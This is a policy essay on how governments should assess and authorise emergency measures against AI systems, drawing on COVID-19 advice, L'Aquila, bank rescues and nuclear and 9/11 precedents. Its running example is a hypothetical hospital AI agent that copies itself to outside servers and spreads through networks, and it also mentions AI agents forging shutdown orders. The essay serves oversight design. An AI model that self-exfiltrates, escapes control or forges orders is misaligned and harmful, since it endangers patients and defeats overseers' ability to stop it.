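Experts who have seen all of a developer's evidence still have to decide what to tell the minister. They can describe what the system did, explain what a shutdown would achieve, or recommend whether to order one. If they don't separate these, the minister may just approve a decision that an engineer has already made.

### Taking one incident report apart

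Suppose 40 hospitals use an AI agent to book appointments and write discharge letters, and a testing institute sends the health minister this invented warning:

> The agent has shown a concerning ability to copy itself to outside servers, but the risk is manageable at present. A full shutdown would be disproportionate given the effect on hospitals. We recommend closer monitoring.

The only technical finding in this statement is that the agent can copy itself. "Concerning", "manageable" and "disproportionate" are judgements about how much danger the public should accept. The table separates the technical questions from the political ones.

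| Question | What the minister should read | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: can the agent copy itself, and how sure are we? | It did so in 3 of 20 tests. If it keeps running, there is about a 30% chance that it will get a working copy onto an outside server within 24 hours. The true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 50%, because we have seen only two of the five days of logs. | The institute |
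| Options: what would each measure stop, and what would it break? | Monitoring would probably detect a copy but wouldn't prevent one. Cutting the agent's internet access would prevent nearly all copying, but hospitals would have to book appointments by phone. A full shutdown would add little protection and would also stop the discharge letters. | The institute, with the health department and the hospitals |
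| Value: is that cost acceptable? | Left blank | The minister |

The new version is longer and less reassuring. It also adds a third option, which is to cut the internet access and leave the rest running. The first version covered only monitoring and a full shutdown, so the minister would have chosen between those two.

### How SAGE advised ministers on COVID-19

During the pandemic, the British government tried to keep scientific advice separate from political decisions. SAGE, its scientific advisory group for emergencies, gives advice but doesn't make policy. The Covid Inquiry's report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025; the "Module 2" report), describes how the advice reached ministers. At first, officials in COBR's secretariat sent SAGE most of its questions. The scientists debated them, and SAGE's secretariat wrote up the result as a consensus. The co-chairs,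 chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and England's chief medical officer Chris Whitty, approved it and briefed ministers. In mid-March 2020 the government set up new ministerial groups, and for about two months Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice was reaching them.

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concludes that this obscured their accountability by implying that scientists had dictated policy. She thinks the phrase might also have contributed to the abuse that scientists suffered. After two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in 2021, he needed close police protection for nine months.

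The UK government's claim to be "guided by the science" during COVID-19 was partly true. In *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, Cairney found that policy closely matched SAGE's advice just before the first lockdown. He also found that ministers relied on their advisers to define the problem and identify feasible solutions. When advisers decide which solutions are feasible, they make part of the political decision themselves.

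Technical advisers may also guess at what politicians will accept. John Edmunds, who modelled the Covid-19 epidemic for SAGE, told the UK inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers hadn't said what they would rule out, so the scientists guessed, and ministers learned less about lockdowns as a result.

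Whitty seems to have made a political judgement too. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the experts didn't advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, Whitty also "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment". He may just have been cautious about getting ahead of the World Health Organization. Still, ministers should have decided whether being first mattered.

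The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have started a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling in which the earlier start would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, estimated that reaching a consensus took two extra days at most, so SAGE's way of working explains little of the delay. The inquiry attributes the delay more to a general lack of urgency, too little testing and misleading assurances from the health department.

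The consensus approach had a different drawback, because the minutes left out minority views and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, thought that presenting a single view would push ministers toward a particular course of action. Hallett nevertheless judged the approach effective on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave a good reason to favour it. A prime minister who received several conflicting opinions from the chief advisers would ask them which one to believe, and would then be relying on one person's view.

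Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry didn't explore why advisers let faulty assumptions go unchallenged. One was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions. Heneghan isn't neutral, since he was among the dissenting scientists who met Boris Johnson in September 2020, but the example is a good one. Whitty helped spread the idea at a press conference on 12 March. According to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*, Robert West, a member of SAGE's behavioural science group, later said that the term certainly hadn't come from the group and wasn't used in behavioural science. If the written advice had named who supported each claim, someone might have noticed earlier that this one hadn't come from the group.

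Ministers also had trouble using the advice they got. In autumn 2020 they justified a second lockdown partly with worst-case scenarios, which show how bad things could get if nobody acts. Newspapers and politicians treated these scenarios as forecasts and attacked the modellers when the scenarios didn't come true.

SAGE had no economic equivalent. A briefing paper for the Chancellor that September called a short lockdown "catastrophic" but didn't analyse the economic effect of not having one. Like the invented hospital warning, the paper gave a verdict without comparing the options.

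### What the courts decided about L'Aquila

In early 2009 small tremors shook L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a former laboratory technician alarmed residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's civil protection agency, called a meeting of experts in the city for 31 March. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the scientific community had assured him the situation was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

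In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The trial judge, Marco Billi, found that they had failed in their legal duty to assess the risk, but he didn't blame them for failing to predict the earthquake. Physics World reports that he also condemned their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso.

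In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. The judges thought Billi should have examined the content of the experts' analysis, and that nobody could fault them for saying the tremors gave no reason to think a major earthquake had become more likely. Many seismologists disagree and say small tremors can raise the risk. The court cleared De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but not 13 others, and cut his sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2015 Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

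In the end, the Italian courts held only one person criminally responsible, the official who had reassured the public. The six scientists never went to prison, and no court convicted them of failing to predict the earthquake, though people often remember the case that way.

The experts still could have done better. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the prosecutor, Romolo Como, pointed out that one of them, Franco Barberi, had asked the others at the meeting about the energy-discharge idea and that none had replied. Experts should publicly correct an official who misstates the science in their name, and these experts had six days to do so.

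The L'Aquila case depended on Italian criminal law, so it is little guide to whether an adviser in London or Washington could face prosecution. It also can't show how many people would have lived if officials had been less reassuring. In a later civil case about the deaths of several students, judges blamed the students' own decisions, not the experts' meeting, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*.

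### How far an adviser should go

Some people think advisers should only inform. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the group's essential task is to give decision-makers a clear and accurate summary of current knowledge. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes a more ambitious role. His "honest brokers" set out the range of possible policies so that politicians can choose among them. Other experts only answer factual questions, or act as "issue advocates" and argue for one policy. An honest broker would have told the health minister about the option of cutting the agent's internet access, whereas someone who only answered the minister's questions might not have.

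The case for letting advisers recommend an option is that ministers have little time and may not understand what they read. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A minister in that position might decide better with an expert's recommendation than with a neutral list of options. The inquiry defends the March 2020 lockdown partly because governments had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose it.

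Philosophers have a deeper objection to this separation, known as the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical matter. For example, people rightly want more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

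A little arithmetic shows how this affects the hospital agent. Suppose that cutting its internet access costs *C*, whether or not it would have escaped, and prevents any escape. An escape would cost *L*, and its probability is *p*. Leaving the agent connected then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so the minister should disconnect it if

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If an escape would be ten times as bad as the disruption from disconnecting the agent, the threshold for disconnecting it is 10%, and the institute's 30% estimate is well above that. If an escape would be only twice as bad, the threshold is 50% and the agent should stay connected. An institute that tells the minister there is "no credible risk of escape" has applied its own threshold, and therefore its own view of how bad an escape would be compared with the disruption, without mentioning either.

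Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let somebody else set the threshold. This is a strong reply and the main reason to put numbers in a technical assessment. But Rudner had already pointed out that someone still has to accept that the probability is, say, 30%. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for advisers, who have to express their beliefs in a form policymakers can use. When the evidence is messy, their choice between "medium" and "high" confidence can depend on which error seems worse.

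*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of the pollutant dioxin to argue that scientists choose which errors to risk well before they reach a conclusion, when they select methods and classify data. AI testers face the same problem, and they can't ask a minister about every case. If a copied agent runs for four seconds and then crashes, they have to decide whether to count it as a success. Counting it makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving it out makes them more likely to miss an escape.

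Technical advice can't be completely separated from political decisions, but testers can still leave it to the minister to decide how many hospitals to disrupt. They can write down the small choices they make themselves so that others can check them. Ministers could also agree on some thresholds in advance, so that testers don't have to invent them during an incident.

Advisers can still recommend an action if they state the value judgement it depends on. The institute could write, "If you consider an escape at least four times as bad as a few days of telephone booking, we recommend cutting the internet access." A busy minister can use that answer, and a minister who disagrees with it can see exactly where they disagree.

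### Working rules

The assessors should put their findings in writing, even if they also brief the minister by phone. Two pages should be enough for:

- what the system did, with the evidence for each claim and the name of whoever vouches for it;
- the probability of each outcome that matters, with a range and a time period;
- how confident the assessors are, and which missing evidence could change their minds;
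- whether each number is a forecast or a worst case;
- any serious dissent;
- when the next update will come.

Words like "likely" need fixed meanings in technical advice. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) should have stated more thoroughly from the beginning whether its confidence was high or low.

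Hallett thinks recording every difference of opinion would take too long in a fast crisis. The assessors could limit written dissent to disagreements that might change which option looks best, and let the dissenters write a short paragraph themselves without delaying the assessment. The record should also show who attended as an expert. The *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) list Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, among the participants. An addendum to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) lists the scientists separately from government staff who came to listen and give context.

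A named official should then turn the assessment into options. That official shouldn't be the chief assessor, who may know nothing about hospitals, or anyone whose department would look bad if the incident became public. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers while helping to manage the health department, which he described as "trying to wear two hats". Hallett recommended removing his managerial duties.

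The official would have to combine evidence from several departments, and in 2020 Britain had no obvious office to do this. Robert Harrison, who came from national security work, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) he had been surprised that domestic policy had no equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers a single account of the evidence on foreign threats. The options should always include doing nothing, with its drawbacks worked out as carefully as those of the other options.

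The head of the technical body also needs a written right to address the top decision-maker and get a reply, so that a warning doesn't depend on a well-timed letter like AISI's or an informal channel like CAISSI's. In early 2020, Public Health Wales normally reached Welsh ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, said he couldn't rule out that hearing its view more directly would have changed what his government did. SAGE's scientists got little response to their advice, and James Rubin, who chaired its behavioural group, said the advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

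The government should publish the assessment, the options and the minister's reasons. The UK government didn't publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020, more than four months after the first meeting, and a rival group, Independent SAGE, formed largely because of the secrecy. Vallance now thinks the government should have published them from the start. It never published the economic advice in the same way, which made science seem to have more influence on the decisions than it did.

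In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) promised to try to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable, but left the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure. Ministers have an incentive to withhold advice they ignored, so someone outside the minister's office should decide what to remove from the papers before publication. That person should also set the publication date before anyone knows how the incident will end.

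## Choosing between one decision-maker and several who must agree

A minister with a clear assessment can still make the wrong decision, so a government may want a second office involved before anyone shuts down an AI model. It has three basic options. It can let one office decide, require two or more separate offices to agree before anyone acts (a *dual-key arrangement*), or let any one of several named offices act alone.

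Requiring agreement prevents false alarms but makes the government miss more real emergencies. Letting any office act has the opposite effect.

### Working out the error rates

Suppose two offices assess every alert about an AI system. Each misses 20% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Suppose also that the offices judge independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

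If both offices must agree, the government acts on a real emergency only when both recognise it. They both recognise 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real emergencies, so the government misses 36%. A false alarm requires both offices to be wrong about the same harmless case, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless cases.

If either office can act alone, the government misses an emergency only when both offices miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of emergencies. But it raises a false alarm when at least one office does, which happens in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmless cases.

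To compare the rules, suppose that 5% of alerts are real, that missing a real emergency costs 100 units and that a false alarm costs *F*. The expected cost of each alert is then

0.05 × (share of emergencies missed) × 100 + 0.95 × (share of false alarms) × *F*.

| Rule | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Expected cost if *F* = 5 | Expected cost if *F* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 20% | 10% | 1.48 | 5.75 |
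| Both must agree | 36% | 1% | 1.85 | 2.28 |
| Either may act | 4% | 19% | 1.10 | 9.23 |

The ranking reverses because the benefit of requiring both offices to agree grows with the loss from a false alarm, while the drawback stays the same. Compared with letting one office decide, requiring both raises the rate of missed emergencies by 16 percentage points, which adds 0.80 to the average loss per alert. It also lowers the false-alarm rate by 9 points, which reduces the average loss per alert by 0.43 when the loss from a false alarm is 5, and by 4.28 when it is 50. The two effects balance when the loss from a false alarm is about 9.4, or roughly a tenth of the loss from a missed emergency.

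The single office always comes exactly halfway between the other two rules, so on these assumptions it is never the best choice. When a false alarm causes a loss of 50, it does worse than a government that ignores every alert, whose loss would be only 5.00. The advantages of a single office are that it can act quickly and that voters know whom to blame.

The balance also depends on how likely the alert is to be real. If the chance rises from 5% to 20%, the break-even harm of a false alarm rises from about 9 to about 44. A government with strong evidence can therefore reasonably let one office take measures that would require two offices to agree if there were only a vague suspicion.

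Offices that share information are less independent. If the second office simply adopts the first one's conclusion half the time, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss from requiring both to agree rises from 2.28 to 4.01. That removes half the advantage over a single office. If the two always agree, requiring both makes no difference. This is a problem for AI incidents because both offices may depend on the same developer's logs. They should still share the logs, since an office with less evidence will make more mistakes, but each should write down its own conclusion before reading the other's.

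Waiting for a second office also takes time. If a false alarm causes a loss of 20, the average loss per alert is 1.99 when both offices must agree and 2.90 when one office decides alone. But the single office becomes the better choice if the wait makes the response useless in more than about 28% of the emergencies that both offices recognise.

### Three keys for a failing bank

The closest working precedent is the systemic risk exception in American banking law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, even if customers with larger deposits lose money. The exception lets it protect those customers too.

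Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must first recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, whether following the normal rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and whether the exception would help. Unlike WHO's Director-General, who can overrule an expert committee, the Secretary can't use the exception without both boards' recommendations. The President's agreement isn't formally required, but a Secretary who ignored the President would probably be fired.

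Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology start-ups, and about 88% of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $40 billion, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later reconstructed what officials did that weekend.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 March, 11:15 am | California closes SVB and the FDIC takes charge of it; the Treasury Secretary and the regulators' leaders discuss the failure |
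| Saturday 11 March | FDIC and Federal Reserve staff begin working on recommendations |
| Sunday 12 March, 1:30 pm | The Federal Reserve's board meets to approve its recommendation |
| Sunday, 5:00–5:20 pm | The FDIC's board approves its own |
| Sunday, 5:56 pm | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approves the exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, which New York closed that day |
| Sunday, 6:15 pm | The three agencies announce the decision |
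| Monday 13 March | Both banks open under FDIC control, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

Yellen approved the exception 36 minutes after the FDIC's board finished voting. Requiring three approvals evidently doesn't have to be slow, but the circumstances helped. The agencies' leaders had been talking informally since Thursday evening, and they all knew they had to finish before the banks opened on Monday. Most customers also couldn't move their money over the weekend, whereas an AI agent attacking hospitals would continue through it.

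The three judgements were not independent. Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve exchanged drafts of their recommendations, and both boards voted unanimously. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act: Federal Agency Efforts to Identify and Mitigate Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how the FDIC's lawyers also showed their material to Treasury staff before the FDIC board met. The Treasury made some checks of its own, using banks' public filings and conversations with asset managers and the venture capital industry, whose companies stood to lose money. Overall, though, the process looks closer to three approvals of one shared analysis. Sharing the analysis probably helped officials finish on Sunday, but it gave them less protection against a mistake in it.

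It's hard to tell whether they were right. GAO found that the FDIC's actions "likely helped prevent further financial instability", and withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week. But the Federal Reserve announced a new emergency lending programme the same evening, so nobody can separate the effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC recovered by charging other banks. It also raises the possibility that officials had "itchy trigger fingers" and that other banks could have coped without the guarantee. Rescued customers may also be less careful next time.

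The same paper counts five earlier uses of the exception, all during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Both boards recommended it every time, so there is no public example of either refusing, though officials may have dropped weaker proposals before a vote. In two of the five cases, officials announced help but no Treasury Secretary ever made the formal determination. The announcements may have calmed markets anyway, without triggering the legal duty to notify Congress. An AI regulator could cause a similar problem by announcing that it was seeking a shutdown, because customers might abandon the model before any other office had agreed.

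### What went wrong before the weekend

The longer delay happened at a lower level. GAO found that regulators had identified risks at both banks but hadn't escalated their response in time. The FDIC didn't downgrade Signature Bank's rating until the day before the bank failed.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. Supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it collapsed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and it wasn't clear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said in an October speech that this uncertainty had "impeded timely decisionmaking", according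 to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Supervisors had raised 54 formal concerns with SVB since 2019, but none addressed the risks that caused its collapse.

The review warrants some caution. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the September findings reassess three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman described it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of trying to "rewrite history", and had earlier questioned Starling's connections to Randal Quarles, a former vice chair whom the findings clear of causing the delays. But GAO had already reached the review's basic conclusion that supervisors acted too late.

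Three bodies with clearly assigned approval powers reached a decision in a weekend, whereas supervisors who weren't sure who could decide let the problem grow for months. An AI regulator worried that requiring a second approval would cause delay should therefore also check whether its staff know who can give the first.

Using the exception also brings scrutiny afterwards. The Treasury Secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days, and GAO must review it. Congress later required the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank. A similar rule for AI would make the regulator explain what it knew about a model before the emergency, as well as why it ordered a shutdown.

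### Why the nuclear two-person rule is different

In an American missile launch centre, two officers check that a launch order is genuine and then turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This *two-person rule* guards against a rogue officer or an intruder, but the officers' job doesn't include judging whether launching is a good idea. The President can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

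In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Hering was asking about the President's judgement, and the requirement for a second launch key was never meant as a check on that.

Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles based in England from 1958 to 1963. A British officer held one key and an American officer the other, and a launch required a decision by both governments. Either government could therefore block a launch it disagreed with, even if the other's order was genuine.

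Emergency orders about AI need protection against both fraud and bad judgement. A criminal or an AI agent might forge an order to suspend a rival's model, or steal the password of an official who can issue one. Two people in the same office could guard against this by confirming every order through a separate channel, which should take minutes. But they would add little protection against bad judgement, because they would have the same boss and probably the same evidence, so the government also needs a second office that is free to refuse.

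### One key for a short hold, several for lasting measures

Any one of a few named offices should be able to order a short, reversible hold, because it does little harm if it is a mistake. Long or irreversible measures can do great harm, so they should require several offices to agree. The table shows one possible way to divide these powers, though a government would need to adjust the time limits to its own law.

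| Measure | Who must agree | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut an agent's internet access or pause a new release | Any one of the testing institute, the AI regulator and the cyber agency | 48 hours; no office can renew its own hold |
| Extend the hold | Two of those offices | 14 days, then a new joint decision |
| Withdraw a widely used model | Two of those offices and a minister | Regular review, with published reasons |
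| Delete a model's weights or cut a data centre's power | Two of those offices, a minister and the head of government | Only if no reversible measure would work |

Forty-eight hours should give the second office time to obtain the developer's logs and form its own view. The ban on one office renewing a hold by itself matters because an office that has stopped a model will find it embarrassing to admit a mistake. The grid law, section 215A, similarly requires the Energy Secretary to go back to the President to keep an order in force.

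The number of offices that can act alone has to stay small. On the invented figures above, with a false alarm counted as a loss of 5, the expected loss per alert is 1.10 with two offices and 1.33 with three. With four it is 1.64, which is worse than leaving the decision to one office. Each extra office adds false alarms, and the first three already miss hardly any emergencies.

Some laws already require more agreement for bigger measures, including the US rules on halting share trading and Australia's critical infrastructure law. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't, but Congress could change the bill so that the Homeland Security Secretary acts alone for two days and then needs the Commerce Secretary's agreement. That would be a limited improvement, because the President can dismiss either secretary. A board whose members serve fixed terms would be a more independent second approver.

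### When a hold can't be undone

A 48-hour hold on an AI system can cause harm that officials can't undo by switching the system back on. If the hold stops an agent from sending hospital discharge letters, a patient might go home without instructions about a dangerous drug. An agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases might leave both incomplete. The developer might also lose customers permanently.

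This is a serious objection because a wrongly classified hold falls in the worst cell of the loss table. If officials assign a false alarm a loss of 5 when the true loss is 50, letting either office act has an expected loss of 9.23, more than four times that of requiring both to agree.

A government should define a "reversible" shutdown by its effect on users, not by whether someone can turn the system back on. It could ask hospitals, banks and power companies in advance which AI services they can do without for two days, and require a second body's approval to shut down the rest. For hospital systems, that body could be the health regulator, since it knows more than a cyber agency about hospital work such as discharge letters. Companies would have an incentive to call every product essential, so the regulator should make them demonstrate it, for example by switching the service off during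 an exercise.

Officials should also choose the narrowest hold that would work. Cutting an agent's internet access may leave its other work running, and an order to preserve logs interrupts almost nothing. Some holds will still cause harm. But waiting can cause permanent harm too, particularly if a thief is copying a model's weights, and a short hold may be the only measure fast enough to prevent it.

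### When a keyholder blocks

Requiring a second official to agree also gives that official a chance to obstruct. A trade minister might refuse to restrict an American model for fear of tariffs, or an official might avoid blame by never replying. Developers would also know whom to lobby, and would need to persuade only one office to refuse.

The point of requiring a second decision-maker to agree is that they can refuse, so a government can't remove that right without losing the benefit. It can discourage refusal by setting a deadline and requiring written reasons. If the second decision-maker doesn't answer in time, the decision should pass to a named substitute. Treating silence as consent would be faster, but it would let a government withdraw a model used by millions of people when the second decision-maker hadn't even seen the request.

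Before the US Treasury Secretary can put a large financial company into receivership, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must normally recommend it. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires both to consider doing so if the Secretary asks. Each recommendation needs the votes of two-thirds of the board members "then serving", so an empty seat doesn't count as a vote against, and one dissenter can't block a large board.

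A government could require any two of three offices to agree, so that no single office could block a decision or cause a false alarm. If the third office is as accurate and independent as the others, the government misses 10.4% of emergencies and raises false alarms in 2.8% of other cases. The expected loss is 0.65 when a false alarm counts as a loss of 5, and 1.85 when it counts as 50. Both are lower than the expected losses for every rule in the earlier table.

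The reason to let any office act alone, even for 48 hours, is speed. When the harm from a false alarm is set at 5, requiring two of three offices to agree loses its advantage if waiting for the second makes the response useless in more than about a tenth of the emergencies that at least two offices recognise. A loss that large seems quite likely when an agent is already moving through hospital networks. When the decision is whether to withdraw a model that has been on sale for a year, a day's delay will usually matter much less, and two out of three is probably the better rule. Finding three offices that judge independently may be harder than writing the rule, because in most countries only the testing institute employs many people who can read a model's logs.

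## Delegating authority in advance for when leaders cannot be reached

Two offices can agree within minutes but still have to wait if the next step needs a minister who is asleep or on a plane. A government can prepare by giving a lower office *pre-delegated authority* to act within set limits when the normal decision-maker can't act in time. Similarly, a senior minister in Britain can make emergency regulations if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

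### What a two-hour wait costs

Suppose an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks and the harm doubles every 30 minutes. If *H* is the harm when officials first try to call the minister, the harm after *t* minutes is

*H* × 2^(*t*/30).

The harm doubles four times in two hours, so it grows sixteenfold. An agent that had disabled 50 computers at the start would have disabled 800 by the end. After 15 minutes, it would have disabled only about 71.

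This gives a rough test of whether a junior official should act at once. Suppose the attack has a 30% chance of being real, an order would stop it completely, and the minister would make no mistakes once reached. If *H* is the harm so far, waiting two hours adds 15*H* if the attack is real, or 4.5*H* on average. Acting immediately causes a false alarm 70% of the time. If a false alarm does *F* of harm, acting immediately is better when 0.7*F* is less than 4.5*H*, or when *F* is less than about 6.4*H*. If the minister will answer within 30 minutes, *F* has to be less than about 0.4*H*. The argument for delegation therefore depends heavily on how long the leader will be out of reach.

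Harm rarely doubles for long, though. If the WannaCry ransomware had started on one computer and doubled every 30 minutes for a day, it would have infected about 280 trillion computers. It actually infected a little over 200,000. Malicious software runs out of vulnerable machines, and people find ways to stop it.

Not all harm grows by doubling. When Grok was producing sexualised images at its peak rate, a two-hour wait would have added about 13,400 of them. That is a lot of harm, but it grows only in proportion to the delay. Once a thief has finished copying a model's weights, a faster order can't undo the theft. Before assuming that every minute matters, officials should ask the assessors how fast the harm is growing and how many targets are left.

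### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, aviation officials who wanted a fighter to follow a hijacked airliner had to ask the Pentagon's command centre, which then sought approval from the Defense Secretary's office, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. On the morning of the attacks, Major General Larry Arnold, who ran air defence for the continental United States, told a subordinate to launch the fighters and "get authorities later", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even so, the pilots received their order only seconds before the first plane hit the World Trade Center.

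Nobody had arranged a similar shortcut for shooting down an airliner. President George W. Bush was in Florida and then on Air Force One, and his line to the White House shelter kept cutting out. For a time he couldn't reach the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who had gone outside to help with the rescue at the Pentagon.

The last hijacked aircraft, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The 9/11 Commission concluded that between 10:10 and 10:15 Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage it, when nobody in the White House shelter knew it had already crashed. Cheney said President Bush had agreed to this in an earlier call, but the Commission found no documentary evidence of that call. An aide suggested checking with Bush, who confirmed the order by 10:20.

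The air defence centre for the north-east received the shoot-down order at 10:31, in an instant message. Its commander didn't pass it on because he didn't understand its implications, and two of his officers were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The fighters over Washington had been told only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots had the order.

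Other fighter pilots had far more freedom. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions from the White House to a general at Andrews Air Force Base. The general translated them as "weapons free", which left the lead pilot to decide whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the 9/11 Commission that they hadn't known about these fighters. At about 10:30 Cheney also authorised pilots to shoot down another approaching aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

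Delegating authority in advance might not have saved the Capitol if United 93 had kept flying. The Commission estimated that the military would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission and intercept it. Delegation would have saved some of that time, but the pilots would still have needed to know where the plane was. Within weeks, the Pentagon still let two Air Force generals order a shoot-down as a last resort if there was no time to reach the President or the Defense Secretary.

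### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower went much further in the 1950s. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents, writes that he first let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory from air attack, and later against other attacks. Eisenhower approved the broader instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. The commanders could act if they had no time or no means to contact the President, and their authority lasted only until someone could reach him or whoever was acting in his place.

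Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

The delegation was still very wide. A "major assault" on large American forces abroad could trigger it, and the instructions mostly didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Warsaw Pact tanks had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own judgement. The time limit would have helped little, because restoring contact can't undo a nuclear strike. No commander ever used the authority, so it's hard to know how dangerous it was in practice.

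### Fukushima's seawater

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day fresh water was running short, so workers prepared to pump seawater into the first reactor. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, site superintendent Masao Yoshida already had authority over emergency measures. TEPCO's president had also approved the preparations. The industry minister ordered the injection shortly before 6 pm, and pumping began at 7:04 pm.

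Prime Minister Naoto Kan was still asking his advisers whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, TEPCO's representative in Kan's office, phoned Yoshida, learned that pumping had begun, and asked him to stop while the discussion continued. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* records that the company decided to suspend the injection at about 7:25 pm.

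Yoshida quietly told the person in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give. Then he loudly ordered a halt so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes this. Kan approved the injection soon afterwards, and at 8:20 pm Yoshida pretended to resume it.

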